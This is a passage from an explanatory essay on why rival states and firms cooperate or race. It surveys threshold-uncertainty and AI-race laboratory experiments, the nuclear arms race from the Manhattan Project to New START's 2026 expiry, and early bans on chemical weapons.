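| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the last chip | 8 of 10 |

Cooperation reappeared only when a chip was worth more to its buyer than the €1 it cost. Scientists would have made great progress by narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20, but this would not have saved any of the groups.

The students' promises followed the same pattern. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when it was uncertain, about four in five bought fewer, although their pledges were slightly higher. People kept their word when it was in their interest. Even so, two of the 200 students who knew the threshold fell far short of their pledges, causing catastrophe in two of the 20 groups.

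### Can a warning restore cooperation?

These groups had only one chance to choose, while real rivals can watch each other and adjust. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) therefore returned to the ten-round game in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, with 240 people at an Australian university. Groups of six had to reach a target of $120 or lose 90 per cent of their remaining money. Some groups knew the target, and others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly received a warning that narrowed the range.

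| What the group knew about the target | Average total paid | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 9 of 10 |
| $0 to $240 | $101 | 3 of 10 |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 4 of 10 |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 7 of 10 |

The precise warning raised payments significantly. The number of successful groups rose from three to seven, but this could be chance because there were only ten groups of each kind. Only two of the ten groups with the precise warning paid the $132, or $22 per member, needed to be certain of avoiding the loss.

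Uncertainty reduced cooperation but didn't eliminate it. Groups that never received a warning paid about $101, whereas Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that purely self-interested players would have paid about $11. They also cite research finding that people cooperate more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is none. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, groups in some experiments did better when they knew how likely each possible threshold was, but in others this knowledge had no significant effect.

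Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before its developers could lose control of it, so the danger looks more like an uncertain threshold than a known one. Unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, real companies can therefore tell themselves that a little more speed will probably do no harm. The students' purchases all counted towards one total, but in a race one company might cross the threshold alone, which makes a single unreliable rival even more dangerous.

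Barrett and Dannenberg recommend adding a penalty whose size and trigger are certain. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, did this by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. Even if a country was unsure how much damage its own emissions would do, it knew it would lose trade by not joining.

### A race in the laboratory

In the experiments so far, nobody could win just by getting ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play two companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, each player chose to develop it safely, which moved them one step forward, or unsafely, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth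 £2, and a tie split the prize. Unsafe choices also earned more in every round.

The winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. This risk depended on the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafely, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. A player who lost the race faced no such risk.

Among the 338 people analysed, players chose unsafely 56 per cent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted safer choices at 90 per cent. Players chose unsafely 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, a level that the researchers added later. This difference was significant but modest. Players' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices.

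The rules may explain part of this. The table shows what a player could expect to earn in a race of nine rounds, the average length.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | One unsafe choice against a rival who is always safe | Always unsafe against a rival who is always safe | Both always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 | 7 |

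A player who cut corners once could win the whole prize, and even at the highest risk level this carried only a 10 per cent risk. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent therefore did little to discourage a first unsafe step. But the increase made an all-out race much worse, leaving each player with 7 points instead of 27. Players who feared that outcome had no way to agree to avoid it.

The rival's last move was a much better guide to a player's next choice. The odds that a player would choose unsafely were more than twice as high after the rival had made an unsafe move. This looks like retaliation or self-defence, but the researchers caution that it doesn't prove cause and effect, because both players' choices depend on everything that has happened in the race.

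The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen unsafely against a safe rival, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose unsafely again. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

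Most importantly, each player in this experiment risked only their own winnings. Unlike in the models of shared catastrophe, a player's unsafe choices could not hurt the rival, and the rival's restraint could not protect the player. The experiment shows that people will take large risks with their own winnings when a rival might overtake them, but not how they would behave if the rival's winnings, or everyone's, were also at stake. It also doesn't test common knowledge, because both players read the same instructions and could see each other's risk throughout.

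### Does it help to belong to the same group?

Values are harder to study in experiments than knowledge, because a researcher can tell people a fact but can't easily give them new values, and people who already share values differ from others in many ways. Goette, Huffman and Meier (2006), in *The Impact of Group Membership on Cooperation and Norm Enforcement*, avoided this problem by studying the Swiss Army, which assigned trainee officers to platoons at random. After about three weeks, the trainees played a prisoner's dilemma for money, some with a member of their own platoon and others with an outsider. They cooperated significantly more often with members of their own platoon.

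Trust alone can't explain this, since defecting would have earned the trainees more even with a partner who was certain to cooperate. They must have cared about their partner's earnings, or about treating a comrade decently. The effect took only a few weeks to produce, which is an encouraging sign that friendship between rivals may not take generations.

In *The Potential of Social Identity for Equilibrium Selection*, Chen and Chen (2011) found a similar effect in a game closer to the stag hunt. Each player's earnings depended on the lowest effort anyone made, so hard work was wasted if a partner did little. They chose payoffs for which people without a common identity drift towards low effort, but players who felt strongly that they belonged to the same group learned to make a high effort together.

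However, both experiments created a bond among people on the same side, whereas competing companies and states are more like different platoons. The trainees didn't extend their extra cooperation to outsiders, though they weren't especially vindictive towards them either. For rivals to cooperate more in the same way, they would need to feel that they belonged to a larger group, such as a scientific community or humanity as a whole.

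Shared danger may help create shared values. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* draws on two experiments in Spain in which groups of six faced a possible disaster every day for 28 days. Each person received 100 points a day, and the group could prevent the disaster by contributing a total of 300. The researchers also asked people what they thought everyone ought to contribute. Szekely and colleagues, who ran the 2018 experiment, found that higher risk led to stronger norms of cooperation, which eroded more slowly when the risk changed. This supports Wendt's idea that a common threat can change what rivals want, at least among people who had no quarrel to begin with.

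### Can students stand in for governments?

Most of the people in these experiments were students, as in all but one of the 20 comparable studies that Barrett and Dannenberg list. The stakes were also small, since no experiment can ethically make people fear for their lives or their country. The £2 prize in the online race was tiny even for the 44 per cent of players from South Africa, where £2 is worth more than it is in Britain. Barrett and Dannenberg gave each student an extra €20 so that nobody could leave with less than they came with.

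It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Leaders have more to lose than students, so they might take a danger more seriously, but they also have more to win. They have advisers, years of dealings with their rivals and far better ways to communicate than typing a pledge. Experiments are therefore more useful for comparing conditions, such as a known threshold and an uncertain one, than for predicting how often governments will cooperate.

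Leaders also act for other people. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016), Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues had groups elect representatives, who played the game of shared danger for them and then faced re-election. Voters tended to choose selfish players, who contributed little and relied on fairer players to make up the difference. The fairer players mostly did so, so the groups avoided disaster, but those with selfish representatives gained the most. Voters who want to prevent a catastrophe may still prefer a leader who makes the other side contribute more.

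In *Beyond the Group Mind*, Wildschut and colleagues (2003) reviewed 130 comparisons and found that groups generally behave more competitively towards each other than individuals do, particularly in games like the prisoner's dilemma. Experiments with pairs of students may therefore overstate how much two companies would cooperate.

LeVeck and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining*, had 102 senior figures from policy and business, with an average of 21 years' experience, bargain over how to divide a sum of money. These participants were more likely than students or the general public to reject a low offer, even though rejecting it left them with nothing. Dividing money differs from holding back from a dangerous technology, but rivals who negotiate a slowdown must also agree on who gives up what. Experienced negotiators may therefore let a deal collapse over unfair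 terms that students would have accepted.

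## Did shared fear of nuclear war restrain the superpowers?

American and Soviet leaders lived with the prospect of nuclear war for four decades. Neither country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Yet by 1986 they had more than 60,000 warheads between them. Because they showed restraint in using nuclear weapons but very little in building them, the two kinds of restraint need separate explanations.

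### The fear that the air would burn

In the summer of 1942, American physicists met secretly in Berkeley to plan an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, calculated that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and fuse more nuclei until the whole atmosphere burned. Robert Oppenheimer, their leader, took a train to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, a senior scientist on the project. Compton thought even Nazi rule would be better than taking such a risk. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* recounts that the two men still pressed on while others checked the danger, because they thought Germany might be building a bomb too.

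Hans Bethe, another of the physicists, soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. Further work showed that burning air would lose energy faster than fusion could produce it. A 1959 magazine article claimed that Compton had insisted on a risk below three in a million, but Bethe said there was never such a figure because ignition was impossible. Some of his colleagues may have been less certain. James Conant, a leading science administrator, saw the flash of the first test in July 1945 and briefly thought that the atmosphere had caught fire.

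Stafford and colleagues open their paper with this episode as an example of fear of a rival helping to persuade people to accept a danger to everyone. That explanation fits the decision to continue in 1942 better than the decision to test in 1945, because by then the calculations had largely settled the question and Germany had surrendered two months before the test. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in late 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up on a bomb, but his colleagues stayed.

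The same worry had come up in Germany. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue indefinitely, and getting no clear answer. Hitler joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire. The Germans held back because their scientists doubted they could finish a bomb in time to affect the war, not because of this worry. Still, some people on each side had heard that a bomb might destroy the world. Neither side knew that the other had heard it, and in the middle of a war they had no way to make the danger common knowledge.

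### The offer nobody made

In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority should own the world's dangerous nuclear facilities. America would give up its few bombs once inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and inspections afterwards. Whichever side acted first would be exposed if the other broke its promise. The talks failed, though they might have failed on any terms, because Stalin was already building a bomb.

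The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme, then asked its scientific advisers whether to respond with an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super". The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, advised against it. No member endorsed an all-out effort, but they disagreed about what to do instead. The committee thought the project had a better than even chance of success within five years, and expected the bomb to be some hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones.

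Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They argued that building it would not deter the Soviets from doing the same, and that if the Soviets used one, the United States could hit back about as hard with its stock of atomic bombs. They thought restraint was best whatever the Soviets did, so it did not require trusting them.

The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop such weapons. They thought a test by another power could probably be detected without inspectors inside the country, and that the United States could use its atomic bombs to punish a country that broke the pledge. They also called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", and expected people in other countries to agree. Their short annex combined common values with detection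 and the threat of punishment.

None of these men opposed nuclear weapons in general. The same report recommended studying new plants to produce bomb material and increasing work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. They wanted restraint on one weapon partly because they thought another would be enough.

Teller disagreed. Galison and Bernstein's *In any light* quotes a 1945 letter in which he told Fermi that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, scientists could delay it by some years but not prevent it. He thought international control would have a firmer basis once people knew the full extent of the danger. This is an argument for building a weapon to make its danger common knowledge, and it assumes that rivals will still be willing to give the weapon up once they have it.

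President Truman met his advisers on 31 January 1950, asked whether the Russians could build the hydrogen bomb, heard that they could, and ended the meeting after about seven minutes. Nobody asked Moscow what it would do if America held back. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman told the public that work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In March, according to The New York Review of Books, he secretly ordered an all-out effort. The advisers had wanted the government to declassify enough about the bomb to explain its dangers and to announce that America did not want to build it, but Truman's statement did neither.

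Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, doubted that a pledge would have worked. In his *Memoirs* (1990) he wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and pressed ahead either way. But the committee's majority had not counted on Soviet restraint. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that the majority had been basically right, because the United States could have waited for evidence of a Soviet Super and still caught up. Both men may be correct. The Soviets would probably have raced anyway, and the Americans could probably have safely waited to respond. The United States tested its first full hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in 1955.

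### When both sides knew that both sides knew

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was more than twice as powerful as planned, and its fallout poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. That month the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said publicly that a new world war would mean the end of civilisation. Leading Soviet physicists wrote privately to the party leadership that such a war might end all life on Earth. But Malenkov's rivals attacked the speech because it contradicted party doctrine, which held that only capitalism would perish in another war, and because they feared that the Americans would take his alarm for weakness. Within weeks he had to say instead that a war would destroy capitalism.

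The Russell-Einstein Manifesto of July 1955 tried to get around this kind of pressure. Its eleven signatories, most of them Nobel laureates, included both communists and anti-communists, so that neither side could dismiss it as the other's propaganda. It asked governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not further their purposes. It also warned that if war broke out, both sides would resume making hydrogen bombs despite any ban, because a side that made them would defeat a side that did not. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the manifesto concluded that the only way out was to abolish war. It led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs met regularly from 1957.

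A few days after the manifesto appeared, American, Soviet, British and French leaders met in Geneva. They reached no agreement on weapons, but the historian David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that they left believing their opponents also understood how terrible a nuclear war would be. In 1956 Nikita Khrushchev dropped the doctrine that war with capitalism was inevitable. From about then, the danger of nuclear war was as close to common knowledge as anything is likely to be between rivals.

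The arsenals then grew faster than ever, according to *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, which uses official figures for the American arsenal and estimates for the Soviet one.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1955 | 2,400 | 200 |
| 1962 | 25,500 | 3,300 |
| 1970 | 26,000 | 11,600 |
| 1980 | 24,100 | 30,100 |
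| 1986 | 23,300 | 40,200 |

The models of a shared danger suggest why fear did so little to slow the building of weapons. The harm everybody feared came from using the weapons, not from building more of them, and an enemy with 20,000 warheads was hardly more terrifying than one with 19,000. Yet each extra weapon seemed to benefit its owner, for example by insuring against a surprise attack or giving the air force a bigger role. Two governments could therefore agree completely that nuclear war would be horrific and still both want more warheads.

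The American nuclear stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and was a quarter smaller by 1986, mostly because the armed forces retired old weapons. Over the same period, the Soviet stockpile grew almost fivefold. This isn't a fair test of whether one side's restraint encourages the other's, because Washington kept the size of its stockpile secret and was replacing old weapons with better ones.

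Preparing for war also weakened the restraint on using nuclear weapons. Stafford and colleagues write that President Eisenhower authorized American commanders in Europe to use them if the Soviets invaded, although he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" might start a war by mistake.

### What the Cuban missile crisis changed

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two countries came closer to nuclear war than ever before or since. Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. John F. Kennedy insisted on secrecy because a public trade would have angered his allies and voters. Common knowledge of the danger pushed both leaders towards a settlement, but they could reach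 it only by keeping part of it secret.

A run of agreements followed:

- In June 1963 the two governments set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow.
- In August 1963 they and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.
- In 1968 they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them.
- In 1972 they limited defences against missiles and froze the number of long-range missile launchers.

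None of these agreements required either side to destroy a warhead. The test ban reduced radioactive fallout, which crossed borders, but allowed tests underground, and the United States carried out most of its thousand or so tests after signing it. The treaty's limits matched what each side could detect. Instruments outside a country could detect an explosion in the air, as Fermi and Rabi had expected in 1949. Telling a small underground test from an earthquake seemed to require on-site inspections, and the two sides could not agree on how many to allow. Kennedy wanted at least seven a year and Khrushchev offered three.

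The 1972 freeze had a different gap, because it limited launchers but not warheads, and both sides responded by fitting several warheads to each missile. The limit on missile defences did more to slow the race, because each side had less reason to build more missiles if it expected its existing ones to get through.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably the biggest success of the period. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and only nine have it today. But the superpowers were restraining other countries more than themselves. They had a common interest in limiting the number of nuclear states, and they could offer other countries protection or threaten them. American pressure stopped weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan, for example. Those cases are therefore weak evidence that common knowledge or common values led to restraint.

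### Nuclear winter and the 1985 statement

By the early 1980s the two governments were barely talking. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in its Able Archer exercise, and some Soviet officers seem to have feared that it was cover for a real attack. Historians still dispute how close this came to war. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he had been surprised to learn how many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of America. Although both sides had known for nearly thirty years that nuclear war would be a disaster, Reagan had not realized that the other side thought he might start one.

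That autumn, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues announced their calculation that smoke from burning cities could block out the sun after a nuclear war. In their main scenario, continental interiors cooled to between −15 and −25 degrees Celsius. Soviet scientists got similar results from a similar model, and the two groups discussed them over a satellite link between Washington and Moscow.

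If the calculations were right, a large enough attack would ruin the attacker's own country even if the victim never fired back. Not attacking would then be the best choice whatever the rival did, so neither side would need to trust the other in order to hold back. The implications for building weapons were less clear. Sagan argued that both sides should cut their arsenals below the number that could trigger a nuclear winter, which he put at very roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads. The Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that the theory strengthened the case for its existing policies, including missile defence. One could also conclude that a country should build smaller, more accurate weapons, which would start fewer fires.

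The threshold for nuclear winter was also uncertain, and uncertain thresholds were a poor basis for cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported milder effects, more like autumn than winter. The dispute continues, although a 2022 study in *Nature Food* estimated that famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people.

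Both leaders said they took the idea seriously. In a 1985 interview, Reagan compared the effects of a nuclear war with a volcanic eruption that had once brought snow in summer. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power that March, said years later that the research had been a great stimulus to act. People tend to flatter themselves when they recall their motives, but Gorbachev did act, and gave something up to do so. In August 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. It refused, but he kept the moratorium going until February 1987.

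Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985 and jointly stated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan had already used those words in his 1984 State of the Union address (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). When he said them alone, the Soviets learned only what he wanted them to think he believed. The joint statement put both governments on record in front of each other and their own generals. It also said that neither would seek military superiority, which went beyond fear of war and touched on the reasons for building weapons.

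At their next meeting, in Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons. Both apparently meant it, but neither trusted the other enough to sign an agreement. The talks collapsed over Gorbachev's demand that Reagan confine missile defence research to the laboratory. Reagan saw missile defence as insurance against cheating and offered to share it, but Gorbachev didn't believe that he would.

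In December 1987 the superpowers signed a treaty abolishing all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, and each side's inspectors had watched the other do it. It was the first agreement to eliminate a whole class of nuclear weapons, though it covered only a small part of the two arsenals.

### New ideas or a failing economy?

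Gorbachev called his foreign policy "new thinking". Soviet doctrine had put working-class interests first, but he argued that in the nuclear age human survival and other universal values had to come before class struggle. If he acted on this belief, the end of the Cold War is the best evidence that common values can stop a race between enemies.

Several scholars think he did, and have traced where the ideas came from. Emanuel Adler argued in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) that American strategists and scientists worked out the theory of arms control around 1960. Their Soviet counterparts learned it at meetings such as Pugwash, and it shaped the 1972 limits on missile defences. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) describes the scientists' role in Gorbachev's circle. During the test moratorium, one of his advisers, the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, arranged for American scientists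 to set up earthquake monitors near the main Soviet test site, which showed that the Soviet Union could accept foreign observers. Scientists also persuaded Gorbachev that he could defeat American missile defences cheaply. In February 1987 he stopped insisting on limits to them as a condition of a deal on intermediate-range missiles, and the treaty followed within the year.

Robert English's *Russia and the Idea of the West* (2000) describes a generation of Soviet intellectuals who read foreign books, worked abroad and came to see their country as part of a wider civilisation. Some of them later became Gorbachev's advisers.

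Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth offered a different explanation in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000). The Soviet economy had been slowing since the 1970s, while defence took perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of its output, several times the American share. The Soviet Union was also cut off from the international companies developing new technology. Brooks and Wohlforth argued that it retreated because it could not afford the contest, and that new thinking served to present the retreat as a matter of principle. They noted that many conservative officials and officers also accepted that the country had to cut back.

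The disagreement is about what another leader would have done with the same economy. English replied in 2002 that decline had been obvious for years, and that Gorbachev's predecessors had responded with more discipline at home and more confrontation abroad. Other candidates for the leadership would probably have done the same. Brooks and Wohlforth answered that the costs had become much worse by the mid-1980s, and that leaders often need time to accept bad news.

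Economic decline helps explain why the Soviet Union wanted a cheaper foreign policy, but it is less help in explaining the policy it chose. Nuclear weapons are cheap compared with tank armies, so a poor country that feared its enemies might have kept them, as North Korea has. The Soviet Union did not have to accept foreign inspectors or destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. But a richer Soviet Union might never have listened to Gorbachev's advisers. The case suggests that values can change what a rival does once racing has become painful, but it is weak evidence that they would do so while the race still seemed worthwhile.

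The deepest nuclear cuts came after the hostility between the superpowers had faded. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that he was withdrawing most of America's short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev replied in kind eight days later. Each felt safe acting without a treaty or inspections because he no longer expected the other to attack.

### Why has nobody used one since 1945?

Fear of retaliation can explain why the superpowers never used nuclear weapons on each other, but it less easily explains why the United States did not use them in Korea, Vietnam or Iraq, against enemies that had none. Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999) that leaders came to see using nuclear weapons as something a civilised country does not do. She found officials complaining about this taboo, including the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, who told colleagues in 1953 that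 they would have to destroy it because it stopped them from using weapons they had paid for. By the Gulf War of 1991, American leaders hardly considered using nuclear weapons.

There were other motives in each case. In Korea the generals had few good targets and wanted to save their bombs for a war with the Soviet Union, which might also have intervened in Korea. In 1991 American planners found that it would take many small nuclear weapons to cripple one Iraqi division in the desert. Dulles's complaint is better evidence of a taboo, since he wanted the option of using nuclear weapons and thought public opinion was an obstacle.

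Thomas Schelling's explanation depended less on morality. He thought non-use was a convention, like driving on one side of the road. A small nuclear weapon may do no more damage than a large ordinary bomb, but everyone recognises the line between using none and using one. If a country crossed it, nobody would know where the next line was. Each side respects the line because it expects the others to. In his 2005 Nobel lecture, Schelling called six decades without nuclear war astonishing.

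This also helps to explain why restraint in using nuclear weapons lasted when restraint in building them did not. The line between no use and any use is clear, and everyone would know immediately if a state crossed it. There is no such line between 20,000 warheads and 21,000, and neither side could count the other's warheads.

Someone who observes a taboo against nuclear weapons thinks using them is wrong, and so should still refuse after an enemy has used them, or when no enemy could retaliate. A government that is only following a convention has less reason to refuse in either case. One way to tell a taboo from a convention would be to ask people whether they would support using nuclear weapons against an enemy that cannot retaliate.

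In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino told Americans that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in Syria and that the president could destroy the site with either nuclear or conventional missiles, which would kill about the same number of civilians. They varied how likely the conventional attack was to succeed.

| Chance that a nuclear strike succeeds | Chance that a conventional strike succeeds | Share who preferred the nuclear strike |
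|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 19% |
| 90% | 70% | 39% |
| 90% | 45% | 51% |

Most people preferred conventional weapons when they worked as well as nuclear ones, but half were ready to use nuclear weapons when those worked twice as well. Sagan and Valentino tested a more extreme case in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In their scenario, a ground war in Iran has stalled, and the United States can either press on to Tehran, losing another 20,000 soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on its second-largest city. When the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, 56 per cent of respondents preferred to drop it. When it would kill two million, 48 per cent still did, and nearly 60 per cent said they would approve if the president went ahead. About two-thirds preferred the bombing when it would kill 100,000 civilians with conventional weapons. The difference between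 that share and 56 per cent is a rough measure of how much the nuclear taboo itself reduced support.

These answers suggest that public support for the taboo is shallow, but they don't show that a president would act on them. Respondents answered within a few minutes, didn't have to deal with allies or generals, and took the promised surrender for granted. Tannenwald's evidence concerns officials, who may hold the taboo more strongly than voters do. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran experiment and found less support for the bombing among people they had first asked to consider the laws of war. Even so, a leader who wanted to use a nuclear weapon against a helpless enemy could probably count on more support than the word "taboo" implies.

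### The same words without the limits

The world's nuclear stockpile fell for more than three decades after 1986, but SIPRI expects the decline to reverse (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026). It counted 12,187 warheads in January 2026, including retired ones awaiting dismantlement. About 9,745 were available for use, roughly 130 more than a year before (Kristensen and Korda, *World nuclear forces*, 2026). All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their forces, and France has ordered more warheads and stopped publishing how many it has.

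New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, restricted each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing its limits while the two sides talked, but Donald Trump turned him down, according to Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By December no negotiations had begun.

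One obstacle to restraint is that China has now joined the race and is far behind. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026) puts China's arsenal at about 620 warheads, compared with 3,700 in the American military stockpile and 4,400 in Russia's. The Pentagon projects that China will pass 1,000 by 2030, though China added only about 20 in 2025. A freeze at present levels would suit the United States and Russia much better than China. Trump said in November that the Chinese had offered to stop building if America gave up 2,000 warheads, which he said would be hard to do.

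Trump made the remark on the day he met Putin and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the first meeting between the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers. Their joint text, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints in full, repeats the 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. It promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but sets no limits and no date. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) quotes Putin as saying that nobody would be forced to comply.

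The formula has a mixed history. *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026) notes that the same three countries, with Britain and France, affirmed it in January 2022. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine weeks later. *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (Arms Control Association, August 2026) reports a change in American planning that is hard to reconcile with the idea that a nuclear war must never be fought. The formula meant more in 1985, when Gorbachev had already stopped nuclear testing and both sides soon accepted inspectors.

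Cooperation to prevent accidental war has lasted better than limits on weapons. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) notes that the United States and Russia still warn each other before certain missile launches and run round-the-clock centres for urgent messages. China has refused to join any new agreement of this kind, but it notified Washington before test-firing missiles into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

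## Have states and scientists held back from chemical and biological dangers?

Governments and scientists have entirely given up some chemical and biological weapons and lines of research. This goes further than the superpowers' restraint with nuclear weapons, which they never used on each other but still wanted to have. Common knowledge and common values may explain why, but it also matters how tempting it was to defect and whether anyone would have noticed.

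### A ban on a weapon nobody had

In 1899, at a peace conference in The Hague, governments promised not to use shells whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. Nobody had developed such a shell. Price and Tannenwald write in *Norms and Deterrence* that the delegates agreed largely because they didn't think the promise would matter much. The promise applied only to wars among the countries that had made it, and it lapsed if another country joined the war.

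In April 1915 German troops near Ypres, in Belgium, opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the opposing trenches. Gas was tempting because the western front was in stalemate and Germany had the world's strongest chemical industry. Using cylinders rather than shells kept Germany within the letter of the 1899 Hague declaration, which banned only projectiles designed to spread gas. The German government argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces. Britain replied with chlorine that September, and by the end of the war gas had killed about 90,000 people.

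The promise of 1899 was common knowledge, but the danger of gas was not, because nobody had seen a gas attack. By 1918 millions of soldiers had seen one. Price and Tannenwald nevertheless doubt that horror alone led to the next ban. In Britain and the United States, chemical companies wanted tariffs and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive in peacetime, so both wildly exaggerated what gas would do in the next war. Opponents of gas spread the same frightening predictions, and the exaggerations led to a ban instead of preparations for gas warfare.

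At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts recommended treating gas like any other weapon and forbidding only its use against cities. The US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on first use instead. The treaty containing the ban never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits chemical and bacteriological warfare. The protocol allowed countries to keep making the weapons, and many of them, including Britain and France, reserved the right to use them in retaliation if an enemy used them first.

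Agreement about values was far from complete. During the American debate on the Geneva Protocol, Senator David Reed argued that it was kinder to blind enemies with gas for an hour than to riddle them with bullets. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975.

### Why did armies hold back in the Second World War?

When war broke out in 1939, Britain and Germany assured each other that they would not use gas first. Both had stocks of it and knew what it did, and each knew that the other knew. Apart from a few local incidents, neither used it in battle.

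Britain and Germany seem to have refrained from using gas against each other in the Second World War because they feared retaliation. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not reply in kind. These attacks, and Germany's murder of millions of people with gas in camps and vans, show that the restraint did not come from a general revulsion at killing people with gas.

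A mistake may have strengthened that fear. German chemists had discovered nerve agents, which were far deadlier than any chemical weapon the Allies had. In 1943 Otto Ambros, a chemist who oversaw their production, reportedly told Hitler that the Allies probably had them too.

Price and Tannenwald accept that fear of retaliation mattered, but ask why governments feared gas more than firebombs, which they used freely. They also point out that the United States did not use gas against Japanese soldiers in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands, where it would have been very effective and there was no threat of retaliation in kind. They argue that law and public opinion had marked gas as a weapon a civilised country should not use, so armies never made it a normal part of their plans and were not ready to use it when war came.

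Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, attributes armies' restraint in using gas to their culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the right way to fight. British officers disliked gas because it brought civilian chemists onto the battlefield and complicated operations. The German army planned to win by moving fast, and gas munitions would have clogged its supply lines and contaminated the ground.

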